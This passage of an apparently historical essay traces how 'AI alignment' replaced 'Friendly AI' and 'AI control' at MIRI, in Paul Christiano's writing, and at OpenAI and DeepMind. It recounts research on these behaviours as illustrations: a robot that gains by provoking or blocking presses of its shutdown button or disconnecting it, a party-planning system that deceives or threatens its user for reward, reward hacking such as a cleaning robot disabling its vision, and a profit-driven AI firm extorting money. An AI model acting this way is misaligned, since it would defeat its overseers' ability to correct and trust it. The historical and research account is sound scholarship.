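Suppose the robot can fill the cauldron with a probability of 0.90 at best, and can suspend itself safely with a probability of 0.99. Its expected score is higher if somebody presses the button, so it has a reason to provoke its makers into pressing it, or to press it itself. If safe suspension were less likely than filling the cauldron, the robot would have a reason to keep its makers away from the button.

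A possible repair is to add a correction, θ, to the score for suspension:

θ = max E[U_normal] − max E[U_suspend]

Here max E is the highest expected score of any available action. In the example, θ is 0.90 − 0.99, or −0.09. With the correction, the robot's expected score is 0.90 whether or not somebody presses the button, so it gains nothing by interfering.

The correction also removes the robot's reason to keep the button working. If the robot damages the mechanism so that suspension succeeds only half the time, θ changes to 0.90 − 0.50, or 0.40. The robot still expects 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.90 when somebody presses the button, so the damage doesn't lower its expected score. Yudkowsky explained that a robot with this score behaves as if U_normal were its only goal, and may as well disconnect the button. He described another attempt, which fails because a suitable strategy often doesn't exist,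 and called the problem open. That year, Russell's colleagues approached a similar problem by making the robot uncertain about what the human wants.

Nobody has to settle what is good for humanity to work on the cauldron or the button, and in this respect the lecture follows the rocket post. Yudkowsky still used the old term, mentioning "the friendly AI problem" in passing and asking his audience how they would build a friendly AI. In October he gave a shorter version in New York, titled *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI* (2016). Its abstract lists "intuitively intended values, meta-values, or simple tasks" as things that people might want to point an advanced AI at, so by then alignment could mean pointing it at any of them.

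### Human interests and operators' interests

MIRI published two different standards for an aligned system in July 2016. On 15 July it retitled its 2014 agenda *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, dropping "superintelligence" but keeping "aligning" and "human interests". MIRI said it changed the title only to distinguish the agenda from a second one, on machine learning. *Revisions*, MIRI's list of changes to its papers, gives the 2016 date, though some people later mistook the change for a 2017 rewrite. The book that included the agenda came out in May 2017.

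This version, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, still refers to "beneficial goals" in its definition. In a new footnote, they write that "aligned with the interests of sentient beings" might be a more careful wording, because nobody should want to benefit humans at the expense of animals or of machines that can feel. They also removed one of their earlier inconsistencies. The sentence that had treated alignment as the last ingredient of a good design now refers to an agent that "actually pursues desirable outcomes".

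Twelve days later, MIRI announced the second agenda. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) asked how designers could ensure that the behaviour of learning systems is "aligned with the interests of the operators", meaning the people on whose behalf a system acts. The following spring, Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, used a similar phrase in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017), the text of a talk at Google. He described the problem as aligning very intelligent AI with "operators' goals".

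| Date | Document | What the system should be aligned with |
|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2014 | Original agenda | Human interests, by reliably pursuing "beneficial goals" |
| 31 December 2015 | Rocket post | Any specific goal |
| 15 July 2016 | Retitled agenda | Human interests, or those of all sentient beings |
| 27 July 2016 | Machine-learning agenda | The interests of the operators |
| April 2017 | Text of the Google talk | The operators' goals |

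Soares and Fallenstein had already written about operators in 2014, two years earlier. In their section on learning values, they said that a system must act according to the preferences of its operators, "or of all humans, or of all sapient creatures". They also warned that total control over a superintelligence would give a few people unprecedented power. They wanted researchers to consider systems that act in the interest of all humanity as well as carrying out their operators' intentions.

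In the second agenda, Taylor and colleagues made the operators' interests the test in the central question. They added that systems should act as their operators intend "without posing risks to society at large", but they no longer made the good of humanity part of the meaning of "aligned".

This brought MIRI's "alignment" closer to "control," the term it had declined. Bostrom's control problem, in its narrower sense, concerned only the project's own interests. In 2014, MIRI had called an AI "aligned" only if its goals were good for people in general, so a machine that perfectly obeyed a dictator would have solved the control problem without being aligned. If alignment was measured only against the operators' interests, that machine could count as aligned too.

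The longer staff account, which did not quite match Soares's memory, offers an explanation. MIRI had once hoped that an AI could work out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection and then act on it, an idea Yudkowsky called coherent extrapolated volition. The rise of deep learning convinced people at MIRI that powerful AI would arrive before anyone could settle the details, and that it would be much harder to understand and direct than they had expected. They decided that the first advanced AI should do only the minimum needed to stop other AIs from destroying the world, and in practice "aligned" came to mean something like "aimable".

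*A new MIRI research program with a machine learning focus* (MIRI, 2016) supports part of this explanation. In it, MIRI gave recent progress in deep learning as a reason for beginning the second agenda. MIRI wanted to study AI "limited to performing instructed tasks of limited scope" rather than AI that tries to improve the whole world over the long term. The announcement does not mention extrapolated volition or a plan to stop other AIs, so the recollection is the only source for those parts.

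### Dropping "value"

MIRI staff give two reasons for preferring "AI alignment" to "value alignment". They did not want people to mistake value learning for the whole problem. They also found "value alignment" confusing, because it can suggest that people and machines each have values and that the task is to bring the two sets together. In everyday speech, "values" refers mainly to human values, and Yudkowsky had used the word specifically for what humanity truly prefers.

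The first reason fits the 2014 agenda, where learning values is one of six topics. But the choice was less settled than the staff recollection suggests. MIRI left "value" out of the title in 2014, but when it announced the machine-learning agenda on 4 May 2016, it called the project "value alignment for advanced machine learning systems". Yudkowsky cited the planned paper under that name in the notes to his Stanford talk, and MIRI still used it on 15 July in an update to its 2014 notice. MIRI dropped "value" from the name only when the paper came out on 27 July.

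MIRI's announcement from that date, *New paper* (2016), does not explain the change. The shorter title suits the contents better, since the problems in the paper include limiting side effects and building systems that stop once they have done a task well enough, neither of which is mainly about learning human values. The staff's first reason is therefore plausible for 2016 too, but no document from that summer confirms it.

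Yudkowsky wrote something close to that reason on Arbital, an encyclopedia site to which he contributed many articles about AI. In *AI alignment*, Yudkowsky (2015) uses "value alignment problem", a phrase he credits to Russell, only for the field's "primary subproblem" of matching an AI's preferences to human ones.

Yudkowsky created this article on 26 March 2015 and last edited it on 27 January 2017, and the page shows only the final wording. One part lists cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell's group introduced in June 2016, among current areas of research, so Yudkowsky must have written at least that part after 2015. His remarks about terminology may be as old as the page, but January 2017 is the only safe date for them. The article also links to an out-of-date "List of Value Alignment Topics", which suggests that the longer name was once used on Arbital too.

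In the same article, Yudkowsky gives "Friendly AI" as another name for the research problem he now calls AI alignment, which confirms that he saw the new name as a successor to the old one. He also mentions "control problem" as an alternative, but objects that it can sound adversarial. MIRI's dislike of Bostrom's phrase was therefore public by January 2017 at the latest, and the evidence for it does not depend on what its staff remembered afterwards.

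## How Paul Christiano went from "AI control" to "AI alignment"

Paul Christiano began to call his subject "AI alignment" in 2017, after Rob Bensinger of MIRI suggested it. Until then he had called it "AI control", following Bostrom, and had kept "alignment" for something more specific. In April 2018 he published a definition of "AI alignment" based entirely on what a system is trying to do.

In 2017, Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory, the mathematical study of what programs can learn from data. According to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast, he then went to OpenAI to do alignment research and eventually ran its language model alignment team. He wrote most of the relevant posts before joining OpenAI, while he was at Berkeley.

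### What he meant by "AI control"

Christiano described his blog as "speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems" on its index page, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* (2016), which he last edited on 2 February 2016. The index had 41 posts under it. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the open letter of January 2015, supported the blog with a grant.

Christiano took the word "control" from Bostrom. In an earlier post, which survives as Arbital's *Scalable AI control*, he defined AI control as the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want them to do, "to the best of their abilities", which is different from confining them. The quoted phrase separates a system's aims from its skill, so a translation program that does its best but translates badly has not failed at control in this sense.

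He also said, more exactly, that people should try to minimise the gap between how well AI systems can serve human values and how well they can serve other values. He thought a gap might appear because engineers could become especially good at building systems with goals that are easy to measure or write down, and human values may not be easy to measure or write down.

One of his examples is a system that plans parties. Its user presses a button to reward it for doing a job well, and it learns to do whatever gets the button pressed. This works while the user can tell a good plan from a bad one. Once the system is a world-class planner, it will produce the plans that look best to the user, which may not be the best ones. It might also deceive or threaten the user to get more reward. The same system would use all its skill if its own income depended on the party, so it is better at serving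 itself than the user.

Another example is a car that learns to drive by copying a human expert. It never learns the wrong goal, but it also copies human reaction times, so when the car in front brakes, it needlessly waits a few hundred milliseconds before responding. Better learning methods could produce a better driver than copying does.

Christiano wanted "scalable" methods, which would keep working, and preferably improve, as AI systems became more capable. None of his examples involves confining a system. In the same post, he also recommended that researchers guide their work by asking whether people with access to human-level mental abilities could write a program as useful as "a well-motivated human with those abilities". He returned to the well-motivated human when he defined alignment in 2018.

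His "control" also differed from Bostrom's, which concerned superintelligence. In Arbital's *Research directions in AI control*, another post from the blog, Christiano wanted to work with existing techniques and speculate as little as possible about future ones. He thought it likely that engineers would learn to make AI systems do what people want by the time those systems could do much, in which case nobody would need a special solution. He worked on the problem in case that guess was wrong.

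### Safety, control and alignment in November 2016

On 19 November 2016 Christiano published a post that compared three names for problems with AI. A machine-written abstract of Christiano's *AI “safety” vs “control” vs “alignment”* (2016) presents them as increasingly specific:

| Name | Problem |
|---|---|
| AI safety | Risks from AI in general, including the two problems below |
| AI control | Making sure that AI systems attempt the right thing and do not pursue the wrong one |
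| Value alignment | Understanding how to build AI systems that match human preferences |

A program-written abstract is weak evidence of what a person meant, but other sources agree with it. *Resolved who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, an internet forum discussion, briefly quotes Christiano from 2016. He preferred "AI control" as the name for the problem of middling scope, which was ensuring that AI systems "don't competently pursue the wrong thing". In 2018, Christiano explained that he had once used "the alignment problem" to mean working out how to give AI systems the same preferences or values as people, including clarifying what those preferences are.

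The word "competently" distinguishes control problems from safety problems more broadly. A self-driving car that hits a cyclist because its camera works badly at dusk has a safety problem, but it was not pursuing the wrong goal. The party planner has a control problem because it competently pursues the wrong goal when it lies to its user for the sake of a reward. Value alignment would be one way to solve that problem, by building a planner that has the same values as the user.

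Christiano probably got the term "alignment", which he used in 2016, from Russell. Years later, he recalled first encountering it in Russell's phrase "value alignment", which he took to mean aligning a machine's utility function with the values of the human race. That meaning is close to the most specific of his three problems.

Some of the current titles on Christiano's blog make his switch from "AI control" to "AI alignment" look earlier than it was. In *My recent posts*, a roundup of a month's writing, he told forum readers that he was continuing to write about "AI control". The list included "Prosaic AI control", in which he argued that researchers should first consider the case where AI involves no "unknown unknowns". He later republished that post as "Prosaic AI alignment". The bibliography entry with the abstract of the November 2016 post also calls the blog "AI Alignment", a name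 Christiano did not adopt until 2017.

### "Aligned" systems in a talk about control

By January 2017 Christiano was using both words at once. His slides for a talk, *Scalable AI control* (Christiano 2017), have the same title as his earlier blog post. The word "control" appears only in the title, and in the rest of the slides he divides AI systems into "aligned" and "unaligned" ones.

The talk begins with a "benchmark AI", meaning any AI system that works well, whether or not it is safe. The task is to take the same ingredients and build an "aligned analog" of it. Christiano set three goals:

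- The analog is aligned.
- It is nearly as efficient as the benchmark.
- Both of these remain true as the ingredients improve.

The second goal, efficiency, is included because people choose which system to use. If the aligned version costs much more to run, its makers have an incentive to "skimp" on alignment, and unaligned systems will gain influence. People would then have to solve a legal and political problem, whose difficulty would depend on how close researchers had come to matching the benchmark. The efficiency goal is a new way of describing the old gap between serving human values and serving other values.

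Christiano sketched an aligned analog of reinforcement learning. An expert trains a weak agent by showing it what to do, giving it feedback, or letting it infer what the expert wants. The expert and the agent then work together, taking longer over each decision than the agent would alone, to reach better ones. Those decisions can guide the training of a stronger agent, and the process repeats. For this to work, the expert and the agent together must outperform the agent alone at every round and must stay aligned, and Christiano listed both requirements as unsolved problems.

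He wrote the sketch as a few lines of code, in which reinforcement learning comes from a library named "capabilities" and the function that builds the agent is named "hopefully_aligned_agent". The code takes the system's abilities as given and leaves only the question of what the system will use them for. The slides don't define "aligned", so they don't show whether he still meant sharing human values. They do show that he was using the word before anyone persuaded him to rename his field.

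### The 2017 email thread

In a 2018 forum discussion, Christiano described how he had come to change the name about a year earlier. Bensinger had started an email thread with about a dozen people who often used the term "alignment", many of them from MIRI. Bensinger proposed that they use "AI alignment" as a synonym for Bostrom's "control problem", and plain "alignment" where the AI context was obvious. His reason was that people already used the words more or less this way.

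That was only roughly true. In its own publications, MIRI had written about aligning AI with human interests, with operators' interests, and with any goal at all. Only months before, Christiano had treated control and alignment as different problems in a post.

Bensinger later clarified that he meant what Bostrom called the second principal-agent problem, between people and their AI. This correction was useful because Bostrom had been inconsistent about whether "the control problem" also covered conflicts among the people on a project.

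The correction also made it easy for Christiano to agree. He had been using "control" for exactly this conflict between people and machines, and considered it the most useful concept in the area. He sympathised with Bensinger and the several others who had objected to the word "control". He said he had no strong feelings about terminology and went along with the consensus of the thread. In 2017 he renamed the blog "AI Alignment" and moved it to a matching web address.

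The group also discussed a compromise definition, under which alignment would mean coping with the fact that an AI is not trying to do what people want. This could be done either by aligning its incentives or by limiting the harm a misaligned system can do, including by boxing it. It is unclear from Christiano's recollections when this wording arose, because he also described a follow-up thread in spring 2018 in which the participants more or less settled on a very similar definition. They decided not to worry much about the difference, since nearly the same problems fell under either version in practice.

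The emails are private, so the public record consists of Christiano's accounts and one sentence of Bensinger's that he quoted. The accounts differ slightly. In the earliest, Bensinger proposed a synonym for the control problem and later narrowed its meaning, while in one from later in 2018 he proposed the narrower meaning from the start. The earliest deserves the most weight because it is closest to the event and contains the quotation. It also fits the dated documents, since Christiano was still giving talks about "AI control" in January 2017 and was defining "AI alignment" by April 2018.

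The consensus Christiano followed was among people Bensinger had written to because they already used the word "alignment" frequently, so it is poor evidence of what other researchers preferred. Agreement about the word's meaning also didn't last. Christiano said in late 2018 that he thought he had misunderstood what Bensinger intended. Bensinger wrote years later that Christiano, like Russell, had a different idea from MIRI's of what the word should mean.

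### The definition of April 2018

Christiano gave his own definition of alignment in a blog post on 7 April 2018. An AI (A) is aligned with its operator (H) when A is "trying to do what H wants it to do". Under his definition, solving the alignment problem means building powerful AI systems that are aligned with their operators.

He compares such a system to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what H wants. The assistant may still misunderstand an instruction, or know too little about the world to foresee an action's bad side effects. Teaching the assistant more about H would make these mistakes rarer but would not make the assistant more aligned, because alignment describes motives, not knowledge or ability.

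By far the most serious mistake on his list is that an aligned AI might build another AI and try but fail to align it. A system can therefore meet the definition and still cause the disaster the research is meant to prevent.

In the post's main example, A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the store to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Whether A is "trying to do what H wants" depends on whether the phrase is read de dicto or de re.

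Christiano intended the *de dicto* reading (Latin for "about what is said"), in which "what H wants" describes the goal as A would describe it. A wants to please H, whatever that requires, and buys apples as a means to that end, so Christiano counted A as aligned. On the *de re* reading ("about the thing"), "what H wants" refers to the thing H really wants, which is oranges. A is trying to get apples, so on this reading it is not trying to get what H wants.

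The first row below is his case. The other rows are variations that show how the readings come apart.

| A's aim | What A believes H prefers | What A buys | Aligned *de dicto*? | Aligned *de re*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To do what H wants | Apples (wrongly) | Apples | Yes | No |
| To do what H wants | Oranges | Oranges | Yes | Yes |
| To earn a commission on apples | Oranges | Apples | No | No |
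| To earn a commission on oranges | Oranges | Oranges | No | Yes |

A single purchase does not show whether an assistant is aligned, because the well-meaning assistant and the one with a commission on apples both buy apples. If H complains, the first assistant buys oranges the next time, while the other looks for a way to keep selling apples. In the last row, A does what H wants only because the commission happens to be on the fruit H prefers, and A would switch to apples if the shop moved the commission to them.

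Christiano thought an aligned assistant should also decide whether to ask H a question by weighing how much the choice matters to H, how confident it already is, and how annoying the question would be. Suppose the wrong fruit would bother H ten times as much as a question, and A thinks it has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. Buying without asking would then bother H twice as much as a question on average (0.2 × 10 = 2), so A should ask. If the chance of error were 5 percent, guessing would bother H only half as much as a question, so A should simply buy the apples. Christiano allowed that A could misjudge this too, and ask too rarely, and still be aligned.

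He called the definition "extremely imprecise", partly because it is unclear what it means for a machine to try to do something. Christiano thought it was a mistake to say that a system is trying to achieve whatever its makers trained it to achieve. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but most people do not spend their lives trying to have as many children as possible. He considered "what H wants" an even more troublesome phrase than "trying". There may be no answer to whether a very simple system is trying to do what H wants, since a program that cannot recognise H can hardly be for or against H's wishes.

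### How the boundary moved

The word changed its meaning in Christiano's writing between 2016 and 2018, while much of the problem he worked on stayed where it was.

| Date | His name for his subject | Meaning of "alignment" or "aligned" |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | AI control | Building systems that share human values, including clarifying those values |
| January 2017 | AI control | A property of safe systems, without a definition |
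| 2017 email thread | AI alignment | Bostrom's second principal-agent problem |
| April 2018 | AI alignment | Building systems that try to do what their operators want |

Christiano's 2018 definition of alignment is closer to his old definition of control than to his old definition of alignment. Getting a system to do what people want "to the best of its abilities" is nearly the same task as getting it to try. He later summarised his former "AI control" as getting an AI to try to do what you want, and the earlier blog post mostly supports that summary. But the gap in that post concerns performance, meaning how much good people can get out of a system compared with what it could do for other ends, while the 2018 definition concerns the system's motive.

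In 2016, alignment included working out what is right or what people value. In 2018, Christiano limited it to whether an AI is trying to do the right thing, and left out the work of deciding what the right thing is. He expected an aligned AI to attempt that work, but thought it might fail, as a person might. It also no longer had to share anyone's values. The assistant in his example doesn't have to like oranges, or even fruit, as long as it is trying to serve the human, H.

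Christiano left this work out because he thought most of it was much less urgent and expected it to need entirely different techniques. Later in 2018 he withdrew part of this explanation, saying he should not have written it because a definition is a bad way to decide which research matters most. He still thought the problems were different in kind and wanted to discuss them separately, whatever their relative importance. He thought the problem of motives needed its own term, but did not much mind whether that term was "alignment".

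The line is hard to draw in practice. Christiano excluded "understanding what humans want" from the alignment problem, but he also wrote that the problem includes clarifying what "what H wants" means and turning it into something that can guide a machine. Perhaps he was distinguishing explaining to a machine what a preference is from discovering which preferences people have. But explaining what a preference is soon requires deciding whether H wants what H asks for today or what H would ask for after a week's thought, which is already a question about values.

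He tested the definition on harder cases in a discussion with Bensinger and others that spring. In one, somebody credibly threatens to blow up the world unless an AI hands over resources, and the AI gives in, which people would later see as a mistake. In another, an AI that does not understand consciousness takes a risk under competitive pressure and runs simulations that turn out to contain terrible suffering. Christiano counted neither as a failure of alignment, since people will face decisions like these whether or not they build AI. But he conceded that if an AI took control of the world away from people and then never managed to resolve such questions, that would probably be a failure of alignment. This concession made the definition depend partly on results, though it was supposed to concern only motives.

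Bensinger's standard was more demanding. He agreed that disputes between people about values fell outside the problem, but he wanted "aligned" to imply that a system fails gracefully, so that a moral error by its developers would not automatically cause a catastrophe. A year after the email thread, Bensinger, who had proposed the word, and Christiano, who had adopted it, were still discussing what it meant.

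Christiano did not always keep to the narrow meaning. *AI alignment topics*, his undated call for research proposals, defined AI alignment as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests". An assistant with excellent motives and poor judgment would not meet that definition. Christiano wrote years later that he had tried to use the term consistently since about the time of the change. Most of his writing does, but the call for proposals is an exception.

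In a postscript to the April 2018 post, Christiano explained that he had adopted the new terminology after some people expressed concern about "the control problem". He also saw a slight difference in meaning. He took the control problem to be how to cope with the possibility that an AI's preferences differ from its operator's. Alignment is one approach to that problem, and it excludes secure boxes because it aims to prevent the difference from arising. By this account, the compromise from the email discussions, which allowed for boxing, was closer to the old control problem than his published definition was. When a forum reran the post later in 2018, Christiano said he should have updated it first.

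Christiano's method changed least. His earlier posts on control were already about shaping what learning systems pursue, and the January 2017 plan for training successively stronger agents was a plan for aligned systems under the title of control, so his posts needed little more than new titles. He thought essentially all of MIRI's work fitted his narrower definition, and therefore saw little practical harm in the disagreement over words.

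## Why machine-learning researchers and labs took up "alignment"

During 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, two of the leading AI laboratories, began to describe their own work as "alignment". The word suits machine learning, in which engineers train a program on data or by trial and error instead of writing out rules for it, but the researchers who introduced it in the main papers of these years did not give this as their reason. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues had presented much of the same subject to machine-learning researchers as a problem of "accidents".

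### How the word fits a trained system

In reinforcement learning, the reward that engineers give a system only approximates what they want. Taylor and colleagues describe a program that learns to play a video game with the score as its reward. If the program finds a glitch that produces very high scores, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the parts of the game its programmers care about. A more capable program is better at finding glitches, so increasing its capability can make it play less as its programmers intended.

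Ordinary machine-learning products have the same gap. Engineers usually measure the accuracy of translation programs with a formula called BLEU, and they have similar formulas for the quality of computer-generated images. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) points out that these measures are not "aligned" with people's intentions, because a program that optimises them directly produces degenerate results.

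Researchers can plot alignment on a graph. Leike and colleagues reproduce results from an experiment with nine Atari games, in which a program learned from people's preferences what counted as good play. The graph plots the program's estimates against the real scores. If the estimates were fully aligned, all the points would lie on a straight line. They came close in Beamrider and Q\*bert, but not in Breakout or Montezuma's Revenge.

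The term "the control problem" fits these cases badly. Bostrom had defined it for superintelligence, and it would be odd to say that a translation program with a flawed score is out of control.

"Alignment" has its own ambiguity in machine learning, because a trained system can fail in two ways. The reward may not express what people want, or the system may not learn to do what the reward encourages. Leike and colleagues call the second failure the "reward-result gap". For example, an agent that explored too little during training may behave badly even though its reward function is correct. "Aligned" can therefore describe a reward, a system's behaviour, or both.

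### "Accidents" and "alignment" in 2016

In June 2016, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The paper defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may result from poorly designed AI systems, and noted that public discussions often called the effort to prevent them "AI safety". It illustrated five research problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

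| Problem | How the robot might go wrong | What causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster | The objective leaves something out |
| Reward hacking | It disables its own vision so that it sees no mess | The robot can satisfy the objective by cheating |
| Scalable oversight | It throws away somebody's phone because it cannot ask about every object | Checking the true objective is too expensive to do often |
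| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | The robot learns by experiment |
| Distributional shift | It cleans an office with harsh chemicals that worked in a factory | The robot's training did not cover its new surroundings |

The first three problems concern the gap between an objective and what people want. The last two can arise even when the objective is right, so the term "accidents" covered more than mismatched goals.

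Amodei and colleagues preferred to describe the risk of accidents in terms of practical problems with modern machine learning. Public discussion had concentrated on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with a badly specified objective. They thought that these scenarios tended to produce imprecise speculation, and that researchers could discuss accidents productively without them. They listed MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute under the heading "Futurist Community" and described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own.

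This reasoning fits the machine-learning explanation for "alignment". It shows that some researchers wanted to discuss the problem without bringing up superintelligence. But it led them to use the terms "accidents" and "safety", which served that purpose well enough.

On 27 July 2016, MIRI put "alignment" and "machine learning" together in the title of its second research agenda, and said it would spend about half of its research time on that agenda from then on. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the text of a talk from the previous year, explains the choice of machine learning. It argues that future AI systems with general abilities might plausibly share many qualities with present machine-learning systems, so researchers should ask how to make systems of that kind act as people intend. MIRI had already adopted the word "alignment" in 2014, for more abstract research.

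The two groups were partly working on the same problems under different names. Taylor and colleagues retell a story about a neural network that the US Army supposedly built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did very well, but someone then noticed that all the photographs of Soviet tanks had been taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days, so it had only learned to measure brightness. Taylor and colleagues wanted a classifier that would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and ask a person for help. They presented this as an alignment problem in July, but wrote that the underlying technical challenge was the same as the one Amodei and colleagues had described in June as a kind of accident risk called distributional change.

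The agendas differed in emphasis. Taylor and colleagues spent less time extending existing lines of research and more time developing new ones. They also had much stronger guarantees in mind than engineers usually ask for, such as a guarantee that a system will make no significant mistakes after a certain period.

On 19 November 2016, Christiano made a fuller case for studying existing techniques. He saw a more than 10 percent chance that people would build "prosaic" AI, meaning a system that matches human abilities without any fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. Engineers would most likely train such a system by reinforcement learning, and nobody knew how to make reinforcement learning serve human wishes instead of some reward that is easy to calculate.

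He imagined an automated organisation trained to maximise profit. It might outcompete human firms at making widgets, influencing governments and extorting money. Its shareholders would benefit only as long as they kept control of its hardware and reward. People could agree to use only weakened systems they could supervise, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage.

Christiano thought researchers could start on this problem immediately. They did not know the details of the eventual system, but a method that worked for any plausible set of details would be a big advance. He also argued that work on alignment matters most if powerful AI arrives soon, which is when it is most likely to be prosaic. Some people at MIRI doubted that anyone could align a prosaic system. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, and that strong evidence that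 this one had none would be valuable, because people would then know they had to rely on coordination.

Christiano's argument is one of the clearest from the period for working on the problem through machine learning. He made it while he still called his subject "AI control", and it did not depend on that name.

### Learning a reward from human comparisons

In June 2017, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind showed how a system could learn its objective from people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) begins with tasks such as scrambling an egg, for which it is hard to write a reward even though people can recognise a good result.

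Their method has three steps, which run at the same time:

1. The system acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that a second program predicts.
2. A person watches pairs of short video clips of the system's behaviour and says which clip is better. The person can also call them equal or decline to compare them.
3. The second program, now usually called a reward model, adjusts its predictions to fit the person's choices so far.

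The reward model assigns a reward to each moment in a clip. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards for the two clips, the probability that the person will prefer the first is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the model gives the first clip a total of 3 and the second a total of 2, it predicts a 73 percent chance that the person will choose the first. The training penalty is −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the choice the person makes. The penalty is 0.31 if she picks the first clip and 1.31 if she picks the second, so an unexpected choice affects the model more than an expected one. Chess ratings work similarly: the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win.

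To allow for human error, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people choose at random 10 percent of the time, so the probability the model assigns to a choice never exceeds 95 percent. To save people's time, they trained several reward models at once and asked people about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most, though in some tasks this made the results worse.

The method needed little human feedback by the standards of reinforcement learning:

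| Task | Comparisons by people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games, but usually short of training on the true score |
| Simulated robot doing backflips | 900, in under an hour | It lands upright and repeats the flip |
| Simulated robot moving on one leg | 800, in under an hour | It learned the behaviour |
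| Driving level with other cars in a racing game | About 1,300 | It stays level for much of the time |

People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the system's interactions with its environment. In the standard tasks, contractors averaged 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, and the whole job took 30 minutes to 5 hours. Christiano and colleagues estimated that, for an Atari game, about 5,000 comparisons would cost $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing would cost about $25. Reducing the amount of feedback much further would therefore have saved little.

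The games already had scores, so the researchers could hide them from the system and use them afterwards to check what it had learned. They found that people had to keep giving feedback throughout training. When they collected comparisons only at the beginning, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies, because the reward model had captured only part of what mattered. Leike and colleagues later reproduced a clearer example, in which an agent's predicted reward kept rising under a fixed reward model while its real score collapsed.

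These experiments show why machine-learning researchers might find "alignment" a natural word, but Christiano and colleagues hardly used it. Their introduction mentions concerns about "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems", citing Bostrom and Russell among others, but they mostly wrote about preferences, goals and rewards. They also described their method as a special case of the cooperative game devised by Russell's group, one in which the human can only state preferences.

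The paper uses "control" in a different sense, in the phrase "continuous control", which refers to tasks where a program moves the joints of a simulated robot. DeepMind's 2015 paper on Atari games, "Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning", used the word similarly. To these researchers, control was a skill the AI system was supposed to have. "The control problem" could easily have confused them, which may have helped "alignment" catch on, but none of them seems to have raised this objection.

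### OpenAI and DeepMind in 2018

The language of OpenAI's official statements changed more slowly than that of its research papers. Clark (2018), testifying for OpenAI to the US House of Representatives on 18 April, spoke of "AI safety" and appended OpenAI's new Charter, which set out its principles. The Charter uses the heading "Long-term safety" and mentions neither an alignment problem nor a control problem. It applies the phrase "value-aligned" to a rival organisation, promising that OpenAI will stop competing with and start helping a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building highly autonomous AI first. Christiano, then at OpenAI, published his own definition of alignment the same month.

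*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, May 2018) uses "safety" in its title and "alignment" throughout its text. The paper addresses a weakness in the comparison method, which fails when a person cannot tell good behaviour from bad. They proposed training two AI agents to argue with each other before a human judge, who would reward the one that gave the most true and useful information.

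Suppose two agents debate where a traveller should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to think of the passport, because mentioning it helps the first agent win. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues said people would have to test.

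They also gave a mathematical argument that debate could help a weak judge supervise much stronger agents. In this argument, the judge is a program that can do only quick calculations. It can solve problems in a class called P by itself and check proposed answers to problems in a class called NP. If two debaters play perfectly, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is a much larger class.

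Counting prime numbers shows how a debate between two agents can help a judge. Suppose one agent says how many primes there are below a million, and how many of them are in each half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. The other agent points to that half, and the first has to divide it again. After about 20 rounds, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. In a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, debate raised the accuracy of a judge that could see only six pixels from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2 to 85.2 percent.

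Irving and colleagues came closest in this group to giving a machine-learning reason for the word. They wrote that "alignment is a training-time problem", because it is difficult to fix an unaligned agent's behaviour and incentives after training. They added that in simple tasks, such as classifying images, existing methods already align a system by having it imitate people. This makes alignment part of machine-learning researchers' normal work. But they were describing the problem, and did not say that this was why they preferred the word.

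DeepMind's paper followed in November 2018. Leike and colleagues stated the "agent alignment problem" as a question: "How can we create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions?" In their formal version, an agent receives observations and follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing its next action based on everything that has happened so far. A solution is a policy that produces the behaviour the user intended.

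DeepMind's definition concerns behaviour, whereas Christiano's concerned motives. His well-meaning assistant who buys the wrong fruit is aligned by his definition but arguably not by DeepMind's. Leike and colleagues also suggested that a more capable agent might be more aligned because it is better at avoiding unsafe situations, but Christiano had deliberately left ability out of his definition.

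They also narrowed the problem to one agent and one user, setting aside whose preferences an agent should follow and how to combine the preferences of different people. They proposed scaling up the 2017 approach, in which a reward model learns what to achieve and the agent learns how to achieve it. This assumes that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, it is easier to judge a result than to produce it.

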